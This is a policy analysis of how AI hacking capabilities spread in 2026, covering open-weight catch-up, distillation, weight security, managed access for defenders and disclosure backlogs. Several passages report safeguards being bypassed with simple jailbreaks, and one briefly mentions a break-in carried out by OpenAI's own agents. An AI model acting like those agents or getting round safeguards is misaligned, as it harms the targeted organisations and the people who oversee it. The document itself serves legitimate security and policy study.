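### When others reached the level of Mythos Preview

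The lag is easier to interpret for a single capability. Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits is the best-documented case.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since limited release |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks or more before April | Anthropic uses Mythos Preview internally | |
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected defenders | |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, a closed model with safeguards | 2 weeks |
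| 9 June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5, which is modestly better at hacking | 9 weeks |
| By 23 June | OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber beats Mythos 5 on important tests | 11 weeks |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 18 weeks |
| Late August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | About 20 weeks |

It is debatable which closed rival first matched Mythos Preview. Epoch AI explained that some testers had used an early internal version, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. The version that defenders received in April was much better at writing exploits. It also completed one of AISI's harder network simulations in three of ten attempts, while no other model had completed it at all. A clearer match came in June, when OpenAI improved its specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber. It outperformed even Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

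The date of the first general release with safeguards is uncertain for the same reason. It is 23 April if GPT-5.5 counts as close enough. Claude Fable 5, publicly available from 9 June, is another candidate, but its high general scores do not show how well it could hack.

The date for open-weight models depends on GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai thought the model capable enough to justify delaying the release of its weights for two weeks while it worked on safety. On 29 September, Anthropic conceded that the lead it had given defenders was over. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

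*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the figures behind Anthropic's conclusion. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. On a second test, of 100 tasks from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both scored zero. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

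Anthropic competes with Z.ai and might benefit if an unrestricted rival model looked dangerous. But the comparison made Anthropic's own restricted model look less exceptional, and CAISI had already rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

The match is less convincing for long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but it was still behind the leaders. Mythos Preview had completed 29% of its runs on a benchmark that Irregular also built. If the scenarios were the same, GLM-5.3 completed at most 23% of its runs, since it never solved the other ten.

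Z.ai's own results were also mixed. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gave GLM-5.3 a slight lead over Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can crash a program when given a description of its flaw. This lead means little because Epoch AI considered CyberGym too easy to separate the best models. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 scored 78% and GLM-5.3 scored 54%.

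The public had about 20 weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of the first open-weight model roughly as good at writing exploits. Anthropic had at least five months, counting its internal use. GLM-5.3 had some safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. For long attacks on whole networks, the evidence up to October suggests that open-weight models had not yet caught up.

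### How the forecasts fared

In June 2026 Anthropic's Jason Clinton expected open models to need 7 to 10 months to catch up with Mythos Preview. That means January to April 2027 if counted from June, or November 2026 to February 2027 if counted from the April announcement. GLM-5.3 caught up at least in writing exploits before either period began, but the forecast could still prove right for the full range of Mythos Preview's abilities.

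Followers matched Mythos Preview at hacking sooner than the previous trend implied, because they also made a jump. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a range of 3 to 13 months. A follower that stayed on the trend, with the usual lag of 4 to 7 months, would have needed 11 to 14 months to match it. Adding only the usual lag to the April announcement would have predicted a match between August and November, which turned out to be closer. One case cannot show that followers will always make a similar jump, but it is a reason not to assume that a surprising advance by the leader gives defenders extra time.

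In *Prediction*, Dborin made the opposite error, expecting an open-weight model to reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. Open-weight models did come close that autumn. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on one widely used index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. But on the forecast date, Raschka's comparison on a different index put the best open-weight model three months behind. Followers had reached a fixed level of capability sooner than Clinton expected, but the frontier had advanced again.

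## Slowing the spread, and whether it is worth trying

If small groups had to wait for costs to fall, they would not get a new capability for years. Yet in 2026 anyone with suitable hardware waited only about 20 weeks for a model that could write exploits roughly as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Three shortcuts explain most of the difference. A well-funded follower can publish its weights, a follower can train its model on a leader's outputs, or someone can steal a model's weights. Developers and governments have tried to slow all three, with modest results so far.

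### Published weights

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It immediately published a version less than a tenth of the size, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full model on 5 November. OpenAI called this *staged release*.

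Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young researchers from Brown University, published first, releasing their own model of the same size on 22 August. They trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The public therefore waited about six months for a model of this size, and the last ten weeks of OpenAI's schedule achieved little. Even the six-month delay depended on several other groups choosing not to publish. OpenAI wrote in August that it had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2.

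OpenAI used the time for research, which Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues described in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Partners at Cornell University tested how credible people found GPT-2's text, and partners at the Middlebury Institute tested whether extremists could adapt the model. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time. The company found no strong evidence of misuse. But GPT-2 was probably too weak to do much damage, so the episode is better evidence of how long a delay can last than of whether delay prevents harm.

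Sharing weights with only a selected group may barely delay their spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta gave researchers its first Llama model on request in 2023, and the weights were online a week later.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for a planned two weeks while selected security partners worked with the model in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

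Axios reported that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise hacking tasks, and that the skill grew faster than the company expected. According to Z.ai's description of the model, quoted by the German site KIberblick, the largest gains were "further up the exploitation chain", where an attacker goes from finding a flaw to using it. By Z.ai's own measurements, the score on ExploitBench more than doubled between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

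The two weeks probably did not make the published model much safer. Baptista and Chen's report on the launch listed three layers of protection: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The first two are part of Z.ai's own service, so someone who runs the weights elsewhere can leave them out. Only the training is built into the weights. GLM-5.3 was still an improvement on GLM-5.2, which refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of Anthropic's tests, while Fasano and colleagues found that the same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

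Closed models are vulnerable too. The Next Web also reported that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing a request that defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects, in models from xAI and Google. But xAI and Google can still fix their models.

The licence also does little to restrain attackers. The Chinese outlet IT Home reported that it requires a security review only for organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to sell access to the model as a service. Criminals would ignore even a stricter licence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cited allegations that Chinese developers had used Meta's models for military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

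The delay did give defenders two more weeks. Without it, the public window after the announcement of Mythos Preview would have been about 18 weeks, so Z.ai lengthened the window by roughly a tenth. Two weeks is enough time to warn software maintainers and fix some serious flaws, but not to replace a hospital's old computers.

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data before releasing it in October 2026. According to Moonshot's figures, which The Next Web reported that month, the removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor scored 33%.

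This method has an advantage over training a model to refuse, which leaves the skill in the model, where a little further training can bring it out. An attacker would have to teach the skill to a model that never acquired it. In a related technique, "unlearning", developers remove knowledge from a finished model. Bernardi and colleagues mentioned it as one of the safeguards that are harder to undo.

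But the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the earlier model. Moonshot gained up to 57.5 points in around three months, and the filtering removed 9.5 of them. At that rate, it set the model back by about two weeks. This estimate is crude, and the true setback may be longer, because points near the top of a test are usually harder to gain. The result fits Anthropic's finding that nobody had explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack. If the skill comes largely from general ability at coding and reasoning, a developer can't filter most of it out without making the model worse at ordinary programming. Filtering may work better for subjects that depend on specialised facts, such as how to handle a particular pathogen.

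Özcan and colleagues proposed that developers open their models in stages and publish the weights only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks. They identified the lack of a shared standard for this evidence as the main obstacle, because one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. As long as that is true, the least cautious of the capable developers determines when a capability becomes openly available, and two weeks of precautions at Z.ai or Moonshot matter only if nobody else publishes a similar model in the meantime.

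### Training on a stronger model's outputs

In distillation, a follower sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The answers are most useful when they include the intermediate steps, because the follower's model can then learn the method as well as the result. This saves the follower much of the trial and error that the leader went through. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed.

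In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Some of the access came through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, so banning an account achieved little because another replaced it.

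On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, Reuters reported in November. The technique is standard and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of it to build competing models.

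Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have a stake in the question, and the models themselves offer only indirect evidence.

Some researchers suspected that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to thenote.app's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, a digest of an Axios story. If so, Z.ai worked quickly, because GLM-5.2 appeared less than eight weeks after GPT-5.5. But it would have been a poor copy for hacking, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench.

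GLM-5.3 is harder to reconcile with the view that distillation explains most of the progress. It roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so Z.ai could not simply have opened an account and collected its answers. Z.ai attributes the gain to practice on hacking tasks, which is enough to explain much of it. Z.ai may also have used the outputs of other models that were on general sale by then, so the case doesn't rule out distillation. But it suggests that a follower can catch up on a dangerous skill without copying the first model that had it.

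The formula for a follower's waiting time gives a rough idea of what is at stake. Suppose that a follower would have to spend *k* times as much without distillation. Cutting it off completely would then add

ln(k) / ln(g)

years to the wait, where *g* is the factor by which costs fall each year. If distillation halves the follower's costs (k = 2) and costs fall sixfold a year, a complete ban would add about four and a half months. If it saves only a fifth of the costs (k = 1.25), the ban would add six weeks. A real ban would leak, so the gain would be smaller.

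Developers can make distillation harder by hiding the model's reasoning and showing only a summary, looking for accounts whose questions resemble a training set, and checking who their customers are. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of writing exploits. Registration is probably the most effective of these measures, since it covers relatively few customers and the skills that matter most. Requiring it for every model would burden millions of ordinary users, and the developer would lose sales to rivals with looser checks.

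### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights immediately gets its full capability without paying to train it, whereas imitating the model loses some of that capability. The weights are hard to protect because they must be on the machines that answer users' questions, often in several data centres.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware before delivery. They then defined five levels of security by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

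| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
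| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues judged that level 5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

The leading developers' published aims are mostly lower. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but not the most sophisticated insiders or state attackers who targeted the company specifically, which is close to level 3. When it revised its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement that level 5 was out of reach. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended about level 2 for models that could greatly help cyberattackers, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. These documents describe what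 the companies intend, which is weaker evidence of their security than a test by an outside team.

One of Anthropic's measures in 2025 was to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. GLM-5.3, for example, takes up at least 217 gigabytes, according to KIberblick. Copying that much through a connection limited to one megabit a second takes about 20 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Such limits interfere little with the service because ordinary text answers to users are short.

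Better hacking models make all of this harder. The break-in by OpenAI's own agents showed that a developer must guard against its models as well as people. Each new model that can find security flaws also gives thieves a better tool for stealing the next one. But the developer can use the same model to look for holes in its defences, and usually has it before thieves do.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that companies should not try to stop the strongest states from stealing model weights. They thought the effort could take years of extreme focus and would drive away talent. At most American AI companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. *Superintelligence Strategy* instead favoured defending against well-resourced terrorist organisations and ideologically motivated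 employees, using background checks, tighter limits on access to the weights, and government intelligence.

They also considered theft by a rival state less dangerous than public release. A state that steals a model has reasons to keep it secret, whereas anyone, including terrorists, can use published weights. This argument is persuasive when the concern is misuse, but a government worried about a rival's military would see it differently.

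Good security can preserve the window only until others train an equivalent model. Against a follower that is 4 to 7 months behind, perfect protection from theft preserves at most 4 to 7 months from the model's release. It preserves more if a thief would otherwise have stolen the model before the developer announced it, because defenders would then have lost time they did not know they had. Unreleased models are therefore the most valuable to protect, even though the public knows least about how developers guard them.

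### The case for lasting controls

Whether delays as short as two weeks or a few months are worth the effort depends on what someone hopes to achieve with them, and three camps have given different answers.

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to keep weapon-like capabilities away from terrorists and small hostile states permanently. They argued that major powers can deter one another with threats, but that terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do. They based their approach on the controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and proposed three kinds of security, covering the chips that train and run models, the models' weights, and how customers use the models.

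Controls on chips are the most developed part of the plan. Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence naming each recipient, and owners would report every resale. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. Updated chip software could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to reach known landmarks, and could shut it down if it was in the wrong country. A chip might also need regular authorisation to keep running.

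One proposal for limiting the spread of model weights is an international agreement not to release models above certain levels of capability, such as that of an expert virologist. Its proponents expected rival powers to see the benefit. Similarly, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure Russian nuclear and chemical material because neither country wanted terrorists to have it.

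The chip controls are poorly suited to how GLM-5.3 spread. A handful of developers trained models of this quality, but anyone could then download one. Three data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold the 217-gigabyte version. To keep a criminal group from using it, officials would have to know what every customer who rents three chips does with them, which they can't learn from a location signal.

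An agreement to withhold weights is more promising, because few companies can train an open-weight model so close to the frontier. It is also the only measure discussed here that could extend the delay from months to years. If Z.ai, Moonshot and the others all withheld their weights, small groups would have to wait years for costs to fall, unless someone stole a model first.

The agreement would also get harder to maintain every year. Bernardi and colleagues cited a 2024 count of 29 organisations that had trained models with more computation than GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained four years earlier. An agreement that three or four companies could keep today would soon need dozens of signatories in more countries, and one defector would be enough to end it. The plan could plausibly delay the spread of a given capability by a few years if governments reached agreement before anyone published,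 but it could not prevent the spread permanently. The chance to delay the spread of hacking at the level of Mythos Preview passed in August 2026.

### Delay as a way to gain time

Helen Toner wrote her essay on adaptation buffers partly as a reply to Hendrycks and colleagues. She agreed that AI could make mass attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society was not ready. But she rejected the conclusion that only strict nonproliferation could help, because as a given capability gets cheaper, restricting it takes ever more intrusive controls.

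Toner still favoured "limited, targeted" efforts to delay the spread. She valued the existing practice in which new frontier models stay private and open equivalents follow months or years later. She also noticed that many people who argue publicly for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they only want to delay open releases by a year or two, stop China from stealing American models, and give defenders a head start. Many of them worry at least as much about AI escaping human control, but find terrorism more respectable to mention. Toner thought this made them less convincing, because listeners hear a demand for permanent surveillance.

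The delays achieved so far are also a problem for her position. A year or two would be enough for a large programme of repairs and training, but the measures of 2019 and 2026 gained between two weeks and six months, and AISI and Barry put the whole lag in hacking at no more than seven months. Her approach still holds up better than lasting control because even a short delay can be useful. Two weeks is worth gaining if some useful job takes two weeks, and a developer can ask in advance which jobs those are.

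Her other suggestion, clearer and earlier forecasts, needs less cooperation from rivals. Forecasting a capability six months before any model has it gives a government as much time to prepare as delaying its spread by six months. Toner praised developers' "uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people with steps towards a biological weapon. Tests of open-weight models before release, like those of Kimi K3 in July, are a weaker form of the same thing. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, above GLM-5.2, and the week's notice did not delay Moonshot's release.

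Forecasts can be wrong, and people act on them less readily than on a demonstration. Few organisations would have rushed to repair their software in early 2026 because of a forecast, but they acted after Anthropic had shown thousands of real flaws.

### Resilience, and the cost of extraordinary powers

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists associated with Princeton, put even less weight on restriction. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that nonproliferation can gain "at most a few months" and that governments should focus on resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them.

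Kapoor and Narayanan called a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not responsible for them, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Such measures can be justified, but they need stronger reasons. Restrictions on releasing models tend to meet the first two criteria, because they fall on companies whose tools have many good uses. They had no strong objection to voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders more time, and they regarded export controls on chips as a modest step too.

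Kapoor and Narayanan worried that a government determined to stop the spread would, if mild controls failed, have to add stronger ones, such as licences for developers, limits on published research or restrictions on where researchers may work. They asked supporters to say in advance where they would stop. They recalled how the American government tried to control encryption software by restricting exports, proposing back doors for the authorities and opening a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later officials undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

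The encryption example is weaker than it looks because encryption mainly protects its user, while a model that writes exploits can be used for defense or attack. Kapoor and Narayanan also cited a closer precedent, the fuzzer, as Carlini and colleagues had. But Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that the early internet had a painful period when teenagers could bring down large shopping sites, and that government action might have reduced the damage.

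People in the industry disagree about whether defenders can adapt fast enough. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents, and its head, Clem Delangue, argued that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web reported that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated. He said that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot, and he wanted developers to stop publishing dangerous capabilities. Both are probably right about different organisations, because Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work in a day and most hospitals don't.

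Resilience is also slow for political reasons, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged. Congress would have to provide money, agencies would have to cooperate, and thousands of schools, utilities and small firms would have to change what they do. Restricting a few AI companies is much easier to organise, which is part of its appeal. So resilience fits a window of a few months no better than the alternatives do, but the work stays useful afterwards, whoever has the model and however they got it. A policy that relies on restriction alone would lose most of its value if one breakthrough made training cheap.

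Bernardi and colleagues offered a way to plan this work by breaking AI harm into a chain of steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. *Capability-modifying* measures, such as staged release, filtered training data and secure weights, act on the first two steps. *Adaptation* takes the spread of the capability as given and acts on the later steps. They compared capability-modifying measures to cutting carbon emissions, and adaptation to building flood defences.

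Adaptation comes in three forms, which an attack on a power grid can illustrate:

- **Avoidance** makes the attack less likely to take place. Countries can agree to pursue attackers across borders, for example, so that fewer people try.
- **Defence** makes an attempted attack less likely to succeed, as when an operator repairs its software or shares warnings with others.
- **Remedy** limits the damage of a successful attack. Hospitals can install backup power, and cities can rehearse restarting the grid.

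A society that adapts well repeatedly identifies risks, chooses responses, carries them out and measures whether they worked. Bernardi and colleagues defined resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle, which they warned can be very slow. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were well known, and some harms may be irreversible if the first response comes too late.

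They recommended staged release because it gives society more time to adapt, and did not treat adaptation as a replacement for restriction. This is close to Toner's view, and events in 2026 support combining the two better than they support either alone. Delays have been too short to protect anyone who did not use them to prepare, but without any delay, even defenders who were working to adapt would have faced models like Mythos Preview in April with no warning.

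The chain is also useful for deciding what to do when the window is only a few months long. Organisations can probably test their backups and rehearse a recovery in that time, while replacing old equipment takes years. Remedies also work against attacks that nobody predicted. They offer less against harms that no one can repair afterwards, such as a deadly epidemic, so the argument for restricting weights is stronger in those cases.

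Changing a routine that has little to do with AI policy can sometimes help. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 built its Firefox exploits from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. Browser makers could shorten that delay without asking any AI developer to withhold anything.

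## Giving defenders early access, and repairing what they find

Early in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving vetted defenders hacking capabilities that they withheld from other customers, so that defenders could prepare before those capabilities spread. This approach is known as *managed access*. Anthropic invited a small number of important organisations, while OpenAI let defenders apply and checked who they were. The models found flaws quickly, but people took much longer to repair them.

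### Two ways to choose the defenders

Project Glasswing began in April with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software. Members could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and stage attacks on their own networks to find weak points.

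On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

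OpenAI had started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to admit people by objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and to automate more of these decisions over time.

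By May the programme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated them with a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit and offered safer help, such as a program that checks whether a system runs an affected version. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and tried it on a deliberately vulnerable practice server, but it would not attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group for authorised attack tests, wrote a program to attack the live site. OpenAI intended this first version to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, but not to be much more capable.

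A narrow programme is easier to supervise, and it can start with software that billions of people use. But it depends on one company's judgement of who is important. A broad programme reaches people nobody would have thought to invite, but an identity check can't show what applicants will do. OpenAI therefore also monitors for misuse, and it warned that it might restrict customers whose activity it could not see. From 1 June it required users of its most permissive models to have logins that resist phishing, since anyone who stole a defender's account would get the same access.

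The two companies' approaches became more alike over the year. By September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. In October, Anthropic offered vetted security teams three tiers of access and said Glasswing members would move into one of them (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Anthropic's generally available models still blocked most security work. By then an open-weight model had roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, so restricting access to a small group had less value.

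Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also described security products that run the model in the background and return only a particular output, such as a suggested patch. The customer cannot ask the model for an exploit. This lowers the risk, but a patch still shows where the flaw is, so Anthropic has to make sure that customers scan only code they own.

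### Who decides

In a May 2025 report, the researchers Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon introduced the term *differential access* for shaping access to advanced hacking capabilities so that the balance shifts towards defence. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) stresses that what matters is the gap between defenders and attackers. Withholding a model from everyone does nothing to widen that gap, and giving it to defenders who have no time to use it does little to widen it. A developer therefore has to manage access, to keep the capability from attackers, and also promote access, to help defenders put it to use.

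Their 2025 report had proposed small coalitions of AI developers and "keystone" defenders, whose software many others rely on. It named Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as examples, and all three became Glasswing partners.

Choosing which defenders get early access gives a developer considerable power. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A security company with the best model may offer its customers something that its rivals cannot. Anthropic and OpenAI also earn money from the access they grant. Once the Glasswing credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens to use Mythos Preview.

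The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* objected that limiting access concentrates control over AI. Anthropic partly conceded the point in April, when it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work. OpenAI still writes its own criteria for access, although making them objective leaves less room for favouritism.

In June the American government took over the decision about who could have access for a few weeks. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, to the public with safeguards that blocked high-risk requests. The government then ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government also asked OpenAI to limit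 its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

One cause of the order was a warning from Amazon, which had found a way to make Fable 5 write *proofs of concept*, small programs that show that a flaw is real. Defenders constantly use these programs to understand flaws and test repairs. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). One critic, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and thought any fix would make the model less useful for defence. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

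A government, unlike a company, answers to voters, which is a reason to let it decide who gets access. But this order sorted people by nationality, and nationality is a poor guide to who is a defender because the volunteers who maintain open-source software live all over the world.

### From discovery to repair

Anthropic has also used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws, and it publishes a running count of the results. The count is the most detailed public evidence of what happens to flaws after an AI model finds them.

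One of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic, is meant to reproduce each candidate flaw and judge how serious it is. If the flaw is real and nobody has fixed it, the reviewer writes a report for the project's maintainers, who then design, test and release a patch. Some maintainers ask for everything at once, so Anthropic sends them reports that no outside firm has reviewed.

The May figures below come from Anthropic's first progress report and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a mailing list on open-source security. Anthropic (2026) published the November figures.

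| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including unreviewed reports | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Reviewers in May considered only flaws that the model had rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. They confirmed that 1,094 of the 1,752 they reviewed were that serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers by then, and that the maintainers had patched 75 of them.

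Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count misses some patches. Maintainers were also overloaded. Finally, it was still early. The person who finds a flaw usually keeps the details private for 90 days to give the maintainers time to fix it, and most of these reports were newer than that.

By November, the share of reported flaws with a known patch had doubled, from 6% to 12%. Even if all 629 patches had been for the 1,596 reports made by 22 May, about 970 of those reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some were presumably false alarms, duplicates or flaws that maintainers saw no need to fix, but the number without a known patch is still large.

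An even larger number of candidates, at least 28,000 in November, had been neither reviewed nor sent directly to a maintainer. Anthropic called human review the rate-limiting step. Reviewers had checked roughly 4,600 candidates since May, or 28 a day. At that pace the rest would take nearly three years, even if the models found nothing new. By comparison, the public window for Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits lasted about 20 weeks. The backlog is less alarming than its size suggests because reviewers can start with the most dangerous candidates, but there are clearly too few reviewers.

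### The dispute over the results

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck considered these results a failure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used Anthropic's ledger, a public list of each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Only 217 entries were marked "fixed" in November. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to its total and just 15 fixes to the ledger. The ledger also listed more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, meaning the flaws had already been found in some other way.

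Garrity also counted 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the standard international catalogue of software flaws. They made up about 0.5% of the year's entries, and he knew of only two that attackers had exploited.

In the German article *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's and found them accurate but selective. Anthropic knew of 629 patches, and the 217 were only those the ledger listed as "fixed". More importantly, the public figures cover only open-source software. When a Glasswing member such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly repairs it, neither the flaw nor the repair appears in those figures. Cornelißen noted that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, though his own site also runs a service that looks for vulnerabilities.

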